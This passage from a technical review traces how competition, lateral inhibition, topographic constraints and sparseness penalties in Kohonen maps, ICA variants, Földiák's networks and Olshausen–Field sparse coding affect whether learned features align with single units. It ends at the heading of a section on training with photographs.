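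Without neighbours, only the term $j = i$ remains, and each unit's weights are the mean of the inputs it wins, as in k-means. When neighbours are included, the average also covers inputs that other units won. Kohonen advises keeping $\sigma$ above half a grid step, because the process can no longer order the units if $\sigma$ falls to zero. At half a grid step, an immediate neighbour still learns at about 14% of the winner's rate.

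The neighbourhood function controls how much a unit learns but does not affect how active it is. Kohonen thinks earlier models lacked such a control. He reports that attempts to build it from neural connections alone have failed, and suggests that in the brain a chemical spreading from active cells might provide it.

### What a unit in a map stands for

If all orientations are equally common, the ten units should end up preferring orientations about 18° apart, such as 0°, 18°, 36° and so on up to 162°. Each unit then wins on a range of orientations 18° wide, so it is selective. But adding 5° to every preference gives an equally good map. The input determines the spacing, while the starting weights and the order of the bars determine where the preferences fall. In a chain of twenty units, each range would be 9° wide, although the input would contain nothing new for the extra ten to detect.

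Each unit in such a map is therefore a sample point on a continuum that it shares with its neighbours. The textbook chapter *Kohonen's Network Model* defines a topographic feature map as one in which the position of the excited zone varies continuously with the stimulus. A bar at 45° falls halfway between the units tuned to 36° and 54°, so neither alone describes it well. Kohonen found in 2013 that a mixture of a few of the best-matching units, with non-negative weights, represents an input more accurately than the winner alone.

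### Orientation maps in V1

V1 has maps of this sort, and Kohonen's rule reproduces their layout in some detail. Obermayer, Schulten and Blasdel, in *A comparison between a neural network model for the formation of brain maps…*, trained a grid of 512 × 512 units and compared it with optical images of V1 in four macaques. Each unit had five numbers: two for the position of its receptive field, two for its preferred orientation and tuning sharpness, and one for the balance between the two eyes. The inputs were random points in the same five-dimensional space.

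In the monkeys, preferred orientation mostly changed smoothly across the cortex and repeated about every 0.7 mm. In some regions, cells with the same preference lay in parallel stripes. Elsewhere there were singularities, points around which the preferences were arranged in a pinwheel. The singularities tended to lie along the middle of the bands dominated by one eye, and the orientation stripes usually crossed these bands at nearly right angles. The model reproduced all these features. Its spatial frequencies and correlations also matched the monkeys' after Obermayer and colleagues put distances on a common scale.

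They attribute the right angles to the loss of dimensions. A flat sheet has only two directions for laying out five properties, and neighbouring units have to stay similar overall. So where one property changes quickly in some direction, the others must change slowly in that direction.

The model explains how orientation preferences are laid out but not why cells have them, because orientation was already one of the five properties in the input. Each unit also represents the average properties of the neurons in a small patch of cortex, so the model's match with the monkey data isn't evidence about how selective single neurons are.

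Competition between single units can also produce an orderly map without Kohonen's rule. Gerhard, Savin and Triesch (2009), in *A robust biologically plausible implementation of ICA-like learning*, trained 400 units on patches of natural images. Single units inhibited one another with a strength that depended on their distance on a grid, and learning used no neighbourhood function. The units learned small, striped receptive fields and formed patches of similar orientation, with smooth transitions in some places and sharp breaks in others. The width of the inhibition determined the size of these patches.

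### Subspaces that compete

In the 1990s Kohonen introduced the adaptive-subspace map, in which each node of the grid holds a few basis vectors instead of one weight vector. The node represents every pattern that is a weighted sum of its basis vectors. These patterns form a subspace, such as a plane through the origin if there are two basis vectors. The distance from an input to the subspace measures how badly the node matches it, and is zero if the input lies in the subspace. During learning, the map receives several versions of the same pattern, for instance shifted, rotated or enlarged, and the basis vectors turn to bring the subspace closer to them. A node can then respond equally to all versions of a local feature.

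The distance from an input to a plane is the same whichever two perpendicular vectors in the plane are used as its basis, so competition between the nodes can determine the planes without determining their basis vectors.

Hyvärinen and Hoyer built on Kohonen's idea in independent subspace analysis, which they applied to natural images in *Emergence of Phase- and Shift-Invariant Features by Decomposition of Natural Images…* (2000). Ordinary independent component analysis (ICA) looks for linear units whose activations are as statistically independent as possible. Subspace analysis sorts the units into groups beforehand and requires independence only between groups. As Hyvärinen, Hurri and Hoyer (2009) explain in *Natural Image Statistics*, the strength of group $k$ is

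$$e_k = \sqrt{\sum_{i \in S_k} s_i^2},$$

where $S_k$ is the set of units in the group and $s_i$ is the activation of unit $i$. Learning makes the group strengths sparse. In the version they applied to images, this amounts to minimising the average of $\sum_k e_k$, with a slightly smoothed square root. The activations must remain uncorrelated and keep a fixed variance, so a group can lower its average strength only by being nearly silent for most images and strongly active for a few.

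Two units in one group show what this cost leaves open. Take the activations $a$ and $b$ from the earlier example of vertical and horizontal edges, and rotate the pair by 45 degrees. The group strength becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{(a-b)^2}{2} + \frac{(a+b)^2}{2}} = \sqrt{a^2 + b^2},$$

which is the same as before. A cost on the sum of absolute activations does change. With four units in two groups, the two costs compare as follows:

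| Activations (group 1; group 2) | Sum of absolute activations | Sum of group strengths |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0; 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (0.71, 0.71; 0, 0) | 1.41 | 1 |
| (0.71, 0; 0.71, 0) | 1.41 | 1.41 |

The group cost rises when activity spreads from one group to another, but doesn't change when it spreads within a group. Rotating a pair also leaves its activations uncorrelated and their variances equal, so the rotated pair still satisfies the constraint. The training objective therefore doesn't favour any one set of axes within a group. Competition determines which group represents a feature, but how the units in that group divide it up depends on their starting weights.

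The results on natural images are a warning against judging alignment by looking at receptive fields. *Natural Image Statistics* reports an experiment with 50,000 patches of 32 × 32 pixels and 64 groups of four units. The units in a group had similar positions, orientations and spatial frequencies, but unrelated phases, meaning that their light and dark stripes fell in different places. Individually, each looked like an edge or bar detector. But they would have looked like that on other axes too. If two units have the striped profiles $\cos kx$ and $\sin kx$, then mixing them gives

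$$\cos\varphi\,\cos kx + \sin\varphi\,\sin kx = \cos(kx - \varphi),$$

which is the same set of stripes shifted sideways. Hyvärinen, Hurri and Hoyer plotted random mixtures of the units in one group and obtained further examples of the same oriented pattern.

The group as a whole is the more stable detector. Its strength changes little with phase but a lot with orientation and frequency, much like the response of a complex cell, a type of V1 cell that responds to an oriented pattern wherever its stripes fall. *Natural Image Statistics* notes that insensitivity to phase isn't remarkable by itself, since summing the squares of random filters often produces it, but only learning combined it with sharp tuning to orientation and frequency. If a further layer had one unit for each $e_k$, those units could be single-unit detectors of "an edge at this place and angle". The cost function acts on the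 group strengths, and these are the coordinates it ties to features.

Groups of units also seem to fit natural images better than single units do. Subspace analysis with one unit per group is ordinary ICA, so we can compare the two models by the probability each assigns to the same images. On patches of 24 × 24 pixels, larger groups did better than single units, and groups of 32 did best. *Natural Image Statistics* cautions that the best size depends heavily on how one first evens out the contrast of the patches.

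### Topographic ICA

In topographic ICA the groups overlap. Hyvärinen, Hoyer and Inki (2001), in *Topographic Independent Component Analysis*, placed the units on a grid and gave each its own neighbourhood, so that the cost is approximately

$$\sum_i \sqrt{\sum_j h(i,j)\,s_j^2},$$

where $h(i,j)$ is 1 if unit $j$ is in the neighbourhood of unit $i$ and 0 otherwise. If each neighbourhood contains only one unit, this is ordinary ICA. If the neighbourhoods form separate blocks, it is subspace analysis.

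Overlap between neighbourhoods restores some of the preference for particular axes. Rotating two adjacent units does not affect any neighbourhood that contains both, but it can affect those that contain only one. In the version in *Natural Image Statistics*, the neighbourhoods are 5 × 5 squares on a grid of 256 units that wraps around at its edges. Two units side by side share 20 neighbourhoods, and each belongs to five more without the other, so rotating the pair can change only 10 of the 256 terms in the cost.

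When topographic ICA was trained on natural images, its units learned receptive fields like those of ordinary ICA, but arranged in an orderly way. Position and orientation changed mostly smoothly across the grid, and units tuned to low spatial frequencies gathered in one area. Phase varied randomly between neighboring units, as it does in V1. This would be hard to reproduce from images with Kohonen's map, which measures the similarity of units by their weights, because a shift in phase can make the weights of two otherwise identical units quite different. Topographic ICA instead places units together if they tend to be active at the same time, whatever the signs of their activations.

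Hyvärinen, Hoyer and Inki obtained clear maps with square neighbourhoods of 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 units. When the neighbourhood included only a unit and its four nearest neighbours, the map was weakly ordered and the result was closer to that of ordinary ICA.

### Topographic deep networks

Researchers have recently added map-like constraints to deep networks trained on a task. Deb, Deb and Ratan Murty (2025), in *TopoNets*, introduced TopoLoss, an extra term in the training loss that encourages nearby units to have similar functions, and applied it to both vision and language models. Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026), in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, then asked whether a penalty of this kind makes single units easier to interpret. They trained vision transformers to sort images into 100 classes and added

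$$\alpha \sum_{(i,j)} \lVert w_i - w_j \rVert^2,$$

where the sum runs over pairs of adjacent units on a grid and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty.

They scored each unit's selectivity from 0 (equal response to every class) to 1 (response to only one class). The average was 0.234 without the penalty and 0.236 with the strongest penalty, a difference well within chance variation. Fewer than 1% of units scored above 0.5 in either case. However, the score treats the 100 classes as the features, so a unit that detected a texture common to many classes would score low even if that texture lay exactly along the unit's axis.

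The penalty did change the combined effect of units. For each of 20 classes, Ranka and colleagues took the 16 units that the class activated most. They copied these units' activations from an image of that class into the network's processing of a different image, and measured how much the class's score changed. The effect was 1.68 times that of 16 random units without the penalty, and 2.79 times with the strongest penalty. They describe these sets as clusters, but the 16 units were only 6% closer together on the grid than in the unpenalised network, where they were about as scattered as random units. The evidence that the combined effect grew is therefore stronger than the evidence that compact groups produce it. With the penalty, accuracy fell from 61.2% to 59.6%.

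This penalty includes the cooperation in Kohonen's rule but not the competition. It is lowest when adjacent units have identical weights, and no unit has to win. The experiment therefore shows that arranging units on a map need not make them more selective, but it does not test what would happen if they also competed.

*Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) also separates the arrangement of units from their selectivity. It compares two copies of a model fine-tuned on the same data, one with a spatial loss and one without. Both copies contained units selective for categories such as faces, scenes and written words. These units formed large clusters in the copy with the spatial loss but were scattered across the grid in the other.

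Some spatial losses discourage units from each having a separate feature. One loss in *Beyond topography* (2025) pushes the cosine similarity between two units' activations across many images toward $1/(d+1)$, where $d$ is their distance on the grid. The target for adjacent units is 0.5, but two units that never responded to the same image would have a similarity of zero. In the convolutional networks trained for that study, stronger spatial constraints reduced the effective dimensionality of the activations.

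## Anti-Hebbian inhibition and decorrelation

Kohonen's rule makes neighbouring units alike, whereas anti-Hebbian learning makes units differ by making the connection between two units more inhibitory when both are active together. If two units often respond to the same inputs, the inhibition between them grows until their activities are no longer correlated. Around 1990 several researchers combined anti-Hebbian connections between units with Hebbian learning from the input, so that each unit would learn something different. In the simplest case, where every unit is linear, we can work out exactly whether decorrelation is enough to align features with units.

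### Principal components in a fixed order

A linear unit's activity is a weighted sum of its inputs, $y = w \cdot x$. Under plain Hebbian learning its weights would grow without limit. In 1982 Erkki Oja added a term that prevents this:

$$\Delta w = \epsilon\,y\,(x - y\,w),$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small learning rate. The unit then learns the first principal component of its inputs, the direction in which they vary most. The second principal component is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to the first, and so on.

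Smith (1995), in *Neural Networks, Information Theory and Knowledge Representation*, derives this result by writing the weights as a sum of principal components, $w = \sum_k a_k e_k$. If $\lambda_k$ is the variance of the inputs along $e_k$, each coefficient changes on average according to

$$\frac{da_k}{dt} = a_k\Big(\lambda_k - \sum_m \lambda_m a_m^2\Big).$$

The sum is the same for every $k$, so the coefficient with the largest $\lambda_k$ outgrows the others until it is the only one left. The equation resembles Grossberg's equation for the units' shares of activity, except that the competition is between directions within one unit's weights.

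Several units that each follow Oja's rule all learn the same component. To prevent this, Sanger (1989), in *Optimal Unsupervised Learning in a Single-Layer Linear Feedforward Neural Network*, put the units in a fixed order and changed the rule to

$$\Delta w_i = \epsilon\,y_i\Big(x - \sum_{k \le i} y_k w_k\Big).$$

Each unit learns from what remains of the input after subtracting the part that it and the earlier units already represent. Mozer's successive pools used a similar subtraction. Sanger proved that, from random starting weights, unit 1 learns the first component, unit 2 the second, and so on.

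Rubner and Schulten obtained the same result in 1990 with one-way anti-Hebbian connections, so that each unit receives inhibition only from the units before it. Unit 1 receives no inhibition and learns the first component. Its signal cancels that component in unit 2, which then learns the second. In Smith's simulation of two such units, the lateral connection had faded to zero by the end because the units were already uncorrelated without it.

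Each unit in these networks has its own principal component because of the order built into the network. Sanger's criterion for a good layer was that a linear readout could reconstruct the input with the least error. Weights that mix the principal components meet this criterion equally well, as long as they span the same space.

### Why decorrelation leaves rotation free

Földiák's 1989 network was also linear, but every unit inhibited every other, and all the lateral connections followed the same anti-Hebbian rule. *Dynamics of Learning in Feature Discovery Networks* (Leen, 1990) observes that the network's units learned mixtures of principal components.

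The example of vertical and horizontal edges helps to explain this. Suppose the activities $a$ and $b$ have an average of zero and are uncorrelated. After the same 45-degree rotation as before, the average product of the rotated activities $u_1$ and $u_2$ is

$$\langle u_1 u_2 \rangle = \tfrac{1}{2}\langle (a-b)(a+b) \rangle = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\langle a^2 \rangle - \langle b^2 \rangle\big).$$

This is zero if $a$ and $b$ have equal variance. The same holds for any number of units and any rotation $R$. If the activities $y$ are uncorrelated and all have variance $\sigma^2$, then

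$$\langle (Ry)(Ry)^T \rangle = R\,(\sigma^2 I)\,R^T = \sigma^2 R R^T = \sigma^2 I,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. A learning rule that stops when the correlations reach zero can therefore stop at any of these codes.

Removing all statistical dependence, not just correlation, would not necessarily help. If the four edges occur equally often and one at a time, the aligned activities are uncorrelated but not independent, since $b$ must be zero whenever $a$ is not. The rotated activities are independent, since each is equally likely to be 0.71 or −0.71 whatever the value of the other, so requiring independence would favour the polysemantic code in this case.

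Principal components usually have unequal variances, and a plain rotation would then make the units correlated again. A network with mutual inhibition can still mix them, because its lateral connections also rescale the activities. For two linear units that learn by Oja's rule and inhibit each other, learning stops whenever

$$Q = s_1^2\,w_1 w_1^T + s_2^2\,w_2 w_2^T.$$

Here $Q$ is the correlation matrix of the inputs within the plane that the units cover, $w_1$ and $w_2$ are weight vectors of length 1, and $s_1^2$ and $s_2^2$ are the variances of the two activities. The two principal components satisfy this equation. There is also a solution for any other angle of rotation, found by equalising the variances, rotating, and rescaling the weight vectors to length 1.

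Smith's simulation of two mutually inhibiting units reached one of the mixed solutions. The variances were 0.132 and 0.288, and both lateral connections settled at −0.314. Under the learning rules, this means the weight vectors were about 72 degrees apart, whereas principal components are always at right angles. The units were uncorrelated in every run, but how they divided the variance and what each one responded to depended on the starting weights.

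### Leen's analysis of mutual inhibition

Leen worked out when a network without a built-in order can still separate the principal components. In the simpler of two models, the lateral connections influence learning but do not change the units' responses. The connection between units $i$ and $j$ settles at

$$\eta_{ij} = -C\,\langle y_i y_j \rangle,$$

where $C$ is the strength of the coupling. The solution with one component per unit is stable only if $C$ is greater than $1/(\lambda_i + \lambda_j)$ for every pair of units, and if the lateral connections adapt quickly enough. Components with little variance therefore need the strongest coupling. For three cells whose critical coupling was 0.294, Leen's simulations gave these results:

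| Coupling $C$ | What the three cells learned |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | One principal component each |
| 0.28 | One cell: the first component. The other two: mixtures, $0.477e_3 - 0.768e_2$ and $0.477e_3 + 0.768e_2$ |
| 0.18 | Two identical cells for the first component, and one cell for the second |

The mixtures at 0.28 have a different cause from those in Smith's simulation. The lateral connection between the two mixed cells is not zero, so by the formula above their activities are still correlated. The inhibition is too weak to separate the cells. At 0.18 it no longer stops two of the cells from learning the same thing.

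In Leen's other model, lateral signals also change the responses, as they did in Földiák's network. The model differs from Földiák's only in having a decay term that pulls each lateral connection towards zero. *Dynamics of Learning in Recurrent Feature-Discovery Networks* shows that the principal-component solution is unstable without this term, so small imperfections in a physical network could determine where the weights settle. With the decay term and strong enough coupling, the solution is stable. The decay favours this solution because only the principal components let the units remain uncorrelated when the lateral connections are zero.

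The lateral connections also have to learn fast enough in this model. In one case the critical value of $C$, here their learning rate, was 0.312. At 0.30 the weights oscillated indefinitely, and at 0.5 they converged to the principal components. At 0.33 both outcomes were possible.

Inhibition between linear units keeps them from duplicating one another, but something else, such as a fixed order or a decay term, has to determine the axes. These are the axes of greatest variance, which need not correspond to anything a person would recognise in a single input.

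### Földiák's 1990 network

In 1990 Földiák published a second network, in which the units are nonlinear and have adjustable thresholds. The lecture notes *自己組織化神経回路モデル (3)* (2009) set out its equations. The inputs $x_j$ are on or off, and the activity of each unit changes according to

$$\frac{dy_i}{dt} = f\Big(\sum_j q_{ij}\,x_j + \sum_j w_{ij}\,y_j - t_i\Big) - y_i, \qquad f(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\lambda u}}.$$

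The $q_{ij}$ are the weights from the inputs, the $w_{ij}$ are the inhibitory connections between units, and $t_i$ is the unit's threshold. The S-shaped function $f$ stays near zero until the total input approaches the threshold and then rises to one, with a steepness set by $\lambda$. Once the activities have settled, each unit counts as either on or off, and three rules update the network:

$$\Delta w_{ij} = -\alpha\,(y_i y_j - p^2), \qquad \Delta q_{ij} = \beta\,y_i\,(x_j - q_{ij}), \qquad \Delta t_i = \gamma\,(y_i - p).$$

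Here $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are learning rates, and $p$ is the target for how often each unit is on. A unit's threshold rises when the unit fires more often than this and falls when it fires less often, so every unit ends up active for a fraction $p$ of the inputs. Rumelhart and Zipser had used adjustable thresholds to help units that never won. In Földiák's network, the thresholds also determine how sparse the code is.

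The inhibitory rule balances when two units are on together for a fraction $p^2$ of the inputs. Since each is on for a fraction $p$, their correlation is then zero. Zero correlation makes two on-off units independent, but it does not guarantee independence for units with graded activities. Even when every pair of on-off units is independent, three or more units can still depend on one another.

The feedforward rule balances when

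$$q_{ij} = P(\text{input } j \text{ is on} \mid \text{unit } i \text{ is on}).$$

As in competitive learning, a unit's weights are an average of the patterns that activate it. But several units can now be active for the same pattern, and each learns from it.

### The bars problem

Földiák tested the network on images of 8 × 8 pixels made up of horizontal and vertical lines. Each of the 16 possible lines appeared independently with probability 1/8, so images contained two lines on average. The network had 64 inputs and 16 units. After 1,200 presentations, each unit had learned to respond to a different line.

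Rumelhart and Zipser presented their lines one at a time. Földiák's images contain combinations of lines, and there are $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ possible combinations, so a pool with a single winner would need that many units. Földiák's network needs only 16 because the code for an image is the set of lines it contains.

The learned weights show why a unit needs inhibition to respond to only one line. If a unit fires only for one horizontal line, its weights are 1 on the eight pixels of that line. Every other pixel is on in 15 out of 64 of the images that contain the line, so the weights there are about 0.23. The line by itself gives the unit an input of 8, but two other horizontal lines and two vertical ones together give it 8.1, even though its own line is absent. No threshold alone could make the unit respond to the first image and not the second, but inhibition from the units for the four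 visible lines can suppress the false response. If units fire together too often, the inhibition between them grows.

Decorrelation of linear units could not have found the lines in these images. All the rows are interchangeable, as are all the columns, and swapping rows with columns makes no difference either. Once each pixel's average has been subtracted, the principal components therefore fall into three groups:

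| Principal components | Number | Variance of each |
|---|---|---|
| All 64 pixels with equal weight | 1 | 1.35 |
| Differences between rows, or between columns | 14 | 0.68 |
| The remaining patterns | 49 | 0.012 |

None of these components is a single line. The 14 in the middle group also have the same variance, so any rotation of them is an equally valid set, including rotations that mix rows with columns. Even an ordered network such as Sanger's would arrive at an arbitrary one of these sets. The correlations between pixels are not enough to pick out one line, so the nonlinear units must be using other information. Gerhard and colleagues call the bars problem a classical test of nonlinear independent component analysis. It is nonlinear because a pixel where two lines cross is no brighter than any other pixel on a line.

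### How the target rate affects what units detect

A unit that detects a single line is active for one image in eight. If the target $p$ is also 1/8, single-line detectors satisfy the rules for thresholds and inhibition exactly, because the lines occur independently. The threshold rule works against units that combine two lines. A unit that fired for either line would be active for 15/64 of the images, nearly twice the target, and one that fired only when both were present would be active for 1/64.

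With a different target firing rate, the same rules could favour different units. Suppose the network had eight units, a target of $p = 15/64$, and a separate pair of lines for each unit. If each unit fired when either of its lines was present, it would meet the target rate, and the units would be independent because no two share a line. These units would be polysemantic, yet they would satisfy the conditions on firing rate and decorrelation as well as the line detectors do. Learning might not reach this solution, since the feedforward weights would also have to support it, but the example shows that inhibition favours one line per unit only when the other settings make it do so.

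Földiák's experiment used as many units as lines. *自己組織化神経回路モデル (3)* includes one exercise that repeats the experiment with 8 or 30 units and another that makes some combinations of lines especially common. These exercises would test whether a unit still learns a single line when the number of units differs from the number of lines, or when certain lines often appear together.

The bars problem later became a standard test. Spratling (2012), in *Unsupervised learning of generative and discriminative weights encoding elementary image components*, used it to check whether a model of cortex could recover the parts that made up artificial images. Success shows that a network can separate independent causes when they exist and the network has suitable units for them.

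### Letters without letter detectors

Földiák's other experiment used 82 characters from the screen font of a Sun-3 workstation, presented in proportion to their frequency in English text. The network had 120 inputs and again 16 units, far fewer than the characters. The published snapshots of its weights go up to 16,000 presentations.

Afterwards each character activated between zero and four units, and the more common characters generally activated fewer. This is the kind of economy Barlow had proposed. The network produced only 48 different output patterns for the 82 characters, so some characters shared a pattern. For example, k, B, R and F all activated the same two units.

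The lecture notes give measures of how much information this code preserved and how much redundancy it removed:

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the character (bits) | 4.34 | 4.22 |
| Sum of the information in each unit taken separately (bits) | 24.14 | 5.86 |
| Redundancy | 4.56 | 0.39 |

Redundancy is the difference between the first two rows, divided by the first. It would be zero if all the units were independent. The network removed most of the redundancy and lost only 0.12 bits, mainly because the characters it confused were uncommon.

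By this measure the code is very good, but that does not mean each unit detects a recognisable feature. The letters k, B, R and F all have an upright stroke on the left, which may have helped activate their two units. Many other letters have one too, so the shared code does not show that either unit detects that stroke. Redundancy depends only on how often the units are on and how their activities are related, not on whether the characters that activate a unit have anything in common.

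Characters also differ from the lines in the bars problem because they appear one at a time. Many characters share strokes, but the images are not built from parts that occur independently. A unit can only group characters by their overlap, as Rumelhart and Zipser's units did, but several groupings now apply at once, and together they identify the character more closely.

### What changed between 1989 and 1990

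Földiák's two networks allow a rough comparison of what inhibition does in linear and nonlinear layers:

| | 1989 network | 1990 network |
|---|---|---|
| Response of a unit | Linear | S-shaped, then on or off |
| Lateral connections | Anti-Hebbian, between all pairs | Anti-Hebbian, between all pairs |
| Average product at which inhibition stops changing | 0 | $p^2$ |
| Target firing rate | None | $p$ |
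| What the units learned | Mixtures of principal components | Single lines, or groups of characters |

Both networks have anti-Hebbian connections and use rules designed to make activities uncorrelated, but only the later network learned units that each detected a line. Inhibition that removes correlations is therefore not enough to align features with units. If "competition" means this kind of inhibition, this result is evidence against the second premise.

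The nonlinearity matters because it makes some rotations impossible. Rotating the activities of two on-off units by 45 degrees gives values such as −0.71 and 1.41, which the units cannot produce. Restricting activities to zero and above has a related effect. But the thresholds, the target rate and the choice of images changed too, so the comparison does not show how much each change contributed. It also does not show that inhibition was unnecessary. In the bars problem, inhibition kept units from responding to images that lacked their line and from learning the same line as another unit.

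The inhibition may not need to be specific to each pair of units, however. Smith replaced the separate lateral connections with a single shared signal, the average activation of all the units, and trained the network on images of the digits 0 to 9. This decorrelated the units only crudely, but they still came to respond approximately to different digits.

More recent work on Földiák's design separates the effect of inhibition from that of the feedforward weights. Drix, Hafner and Schmuker (2020) trace a series of sparse coding networks back to the 1990 model, at first with graded activities and later with spikes. *Unsupervised learning by a nonlinear network with Hebbian excitatory and anti-Hebbian inhibitory neurons* (Seung, 2019) uses a version with graded activities, in which 64 excitatory units inhibit one another through five inhibitory ones. Learning keeps the mean square of each excitatory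 unit's activity near $q^2$ and pushes the average product of any two units' activities towards an upper limit of $p^2$, so the ratio of the parameters $p$ and $q$ sets how similar the activities of two units can be. Because activities cannot be negative, their average product can be small only if the two units are rarely strongly active together. Lowering $p/q$ from 2/3 to 1/3 therefore made the code sparser.

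Seung trained the network on 60,000 images of handwritten digits. Another pair of parameters controlled how strongly the connections into each excitatory unit competed. With one setting, these units learned fragments that looked like pen strokes. When Seung increased the decay of the feedforward connections tenfold and left the parameters for inhibition unchanged, they learned patterns that looked almost like whole digits. The five inhibitory units were active for every image.

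Spratling and Johnson object more generally to inhibition between outputs. They argue that such networks fail to learn suitable representations in some circumstances, and propose that units compete for inputs instead. In their design, a unit inhibits other units' inputs before those units add them up. Two units can then be active together if they respond to different parts of an image, but each still prevents the other from using the same inputs.

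## Sparse coding of natural images

Units can compete for inputs, as in Spratling and Johnson's design, even without built-in inhibition. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties…* (1996), Olshausen and Field looked for a code that describes small patches of a photograph accurately while keeping most units nearly silent. They combined these aims in a single objective function and derived both the units' responses and the learning rule from it. After training on photographs of natural scenes, most units responded most strongly to an oriented pattern at one place in the patch.

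### Reconstruction and sparseness

The model treats each patch as a weighted sum of patterns called basis functions:

$$I(x,y) = \sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x,y).$$

Here $I(x,y)$ is the brightness of the patch at one pixel, $\phi_i$ is a basis function, and $a_i$ is its coefficient. All patches share the same basis functions, which change only through learning, but each patch has its own coefficients. A coefficient is the activity of one unit and can be positive or negative. The cost of describing a patch is

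$$E = \sum_{x,y}\Big[I(x,y) - \sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x,y)\Big]^2 + \lambda \sum_i S\!\left(\frac{a_i}{\sigma}\right).$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalizes activity, where $\lambda$ is the penalty's weight, $\sigma$ is a scaling constant and $S$ is a function applied to each coefficient separately.

The argument for the penalty comes from Barlow. When coefficients depend on one another, their separate entropies sum to more than the entropy of the whole code. If the code still preserves the information in the image, lowering the separate entropies must reduce this dependence. A coefficient that is close to zero for most images and large for a few has low entropy, so Olshausen and Field looked for coefficients of this kind. They conjectured that natural images suit such a code because a few elements from a large set can describe any one image.

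They tried three penalties, with similar results. The table compares the cost of putting all the activity in one unit with the cost of sharing it between two, and adds a squared penalty for comparison:

| Penalty $S(x)$ | Activity (1, 0) | Activity (0.71, 0.71) |
|---|---|---|
| $\log(1+x^2)$ | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| $\lvert x\rvert$ | 1 | 1.41 |
| $-e^{-x^2}$ | −1.37 | −1.21 |
| $x^2$ | 1 | 1 |

The two activity patterns are equally far from zero, but all three of Olshausen and Field's penalties are higher for the shared one. Each penalty rises more and more slowly as $x^2$ increases, so it goes up less when an already active unit becomes more active than when another unit becomes active. The squared penalty also discourages activity, but it depends only on the distance from zero, which rotation preserves. A penalty on activity therefore favours the units' own axes only if it has a suitable shape.

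The penalty $S$ can also be read as the negative logarithm of the probability assumed for each coefficient value. A squared penalty then corresponds to a Gaussian distribution. Lewicki and Olshausen (1999) point out in *Probabilistic framework for the adaptation and comparison of image codes* that a model with Gaussian coefficients and Gaussian noise can describe only the pairwise correlations in images.

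The same difference in penalty guides learning. If vertical and horizontal edges occur one at a time, the aligned and rotated codes from the earlier example both reconstruct every image perfectly, but the aligned code has the lower penalty. Learning lowers the average sum of reconstruction error and penalty, so it favours a separate unit for each edge.

### Inhibition from overlapping basis functions

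To find the coefficients for a patch, the network changes each one in the direction that lowers the cost:

$$\frac{da_i}{dt} = b_i - \sum_j C_{ij}\,a_j - \frac{\lambda}{\sigma}\,S'\!\left(\frac{a_i}{\sigma}\right).$$

This drops a factor of 2, which can be absorbed into $\lambda$. The input $b_i = \sum_{x,y}\phi_i I$ measures how well the image matches basis function $i$, and $C_{ij} = \sum_{x,y}\phi_i\phi_j$ measures how much two basis functions overlap. Activity in unit $j$ pushes unit $i$ down in proportion to this overlap, or up if the overlap is negative.

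Take two basis functions of length 1 with an overlap of 0.8, and an image identical to the first. Unit 1 receives an input of 1 and unit 2 an input of 0.8, so feedforward input alone would activate both strongly. With the penalty switched off, the activities settle when

$$1 = a_1 + 0.8\,a_2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.8 = 0.8\,a_1 + a_2,$$

which gives $a_1 = 1$ and $a_2 = 0$. Unit 1 already accounts for everything in the image that matches unit 2, and its inhibition cancels unit 2's input exactly.

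Without the penalty, the general solution for basis functions of length 1 is $a_i = b_i - \sum_{j\neq i} C_{ij}a_j$. Apart from the thresholds, this has the same form as Hartline and Ratliff's equations for the *Limulus* eye. In the eye, the strength of inhibition generally depends on the distance between receptors. In sparse coding, it depends on how similar the patterns that two units represent are, so it changes as the units learn.

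This inhibition comes entirely from the reconstruction term. Rotating the coefficients and the basis functions together leaves the reconstruction unchanged, so this term has no preferred axes. The preference for single units comes from the penalty, which adds a term to the equation for $a_i$ that depends only on that unit's own activity. Lateral inhibition and this preference therefore have separate sources in this model, although both affect what the network learns.

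In *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*, Olshausen and Field (1996) call the penalty's contribution "self-inhibition". With $S(x) = \log(1+x^2)$, its strength relative to the unit's activity is proportional to $2/(1+x^2)$. This factor is 1.6 at an activity of 0.5 and 0.2 at an activity of 3, so weak units lose a larger fraction of their activity than strong ones. Grossberg's competitive networks also increased the contrast between strong and weak units, but each unit's loss in those networks depended on the signals from the others.

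Once the coefficients have settled, the basis functions change according to

$$\Delta\phi_i = \eta\,\big\langle a_i\,(I - \hat I)\big\rangle,$$

where $\hat I$ is the reconstructed image, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and the angle brackets denote an average over images. This is Hebbian learning on the part of the image that the network has failed to reconstruct. All units share the same remainder, whereas in Sanger's rule each unit had its own.

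If the penalty were zero, learning would stop once the basis functions could together reconstruct every image, even if the functions were random patterns. Inhibition between overlapping functions would still operate, but it would not cause edges to replace the random patterns. The penalty shrinks the coefficients, which leaves a reconstruction error that drives further learning. Olshausen and Field describe the algorithm as a search for basis functions whose coefficients can be shrunk in this way with the least error.

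Doubling a basis function and halving its coefficient would leave the reconstruction unchanged but reduce the penalty, so the functions could grow without limit. To prevent this, Olshausen and Field adjusted the functions' lengths during training so that all coefficients had equal variance.

### Three tests with known components

Olshausen and Field tested the learning rule on three sets of artificial images whose components they knew:

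- In the first set, each pixel had an independent value from a distribution with a sharp peak at zero.
- The second set used gratings, patterns of parallel stripes that fill the patch, in place of pixels.
- The images in the third were made of Gabor functions, striped patterns that fade out away from their centre. These components were not at right angles to one another.

The basis functions started out random. In all three tests, the network recovered the components from which Olshausen and Field had built the images.

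When images consist of independent pixels, the units learn single pixels, which shows that the cost function has no built-in preference for edges. The pixels do not overlap, so the units no longer inhibit one another by the end of learning. The same applies to gratings at right angles. In the test with Gabor functions, the components do overlap, so a unit can match an image quite well even when its own component is absent. Inhibition helps to correct the resulting response.

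Unlike Földiák's bars, Olshausen and Field's components add together where they overlap, as the model assumes. Objects in a photograph usually hide what is behind them instead of adding to it, so success on these tests did not guarantee that the model would find anything recognisable in real scenes.

### Training on photographs

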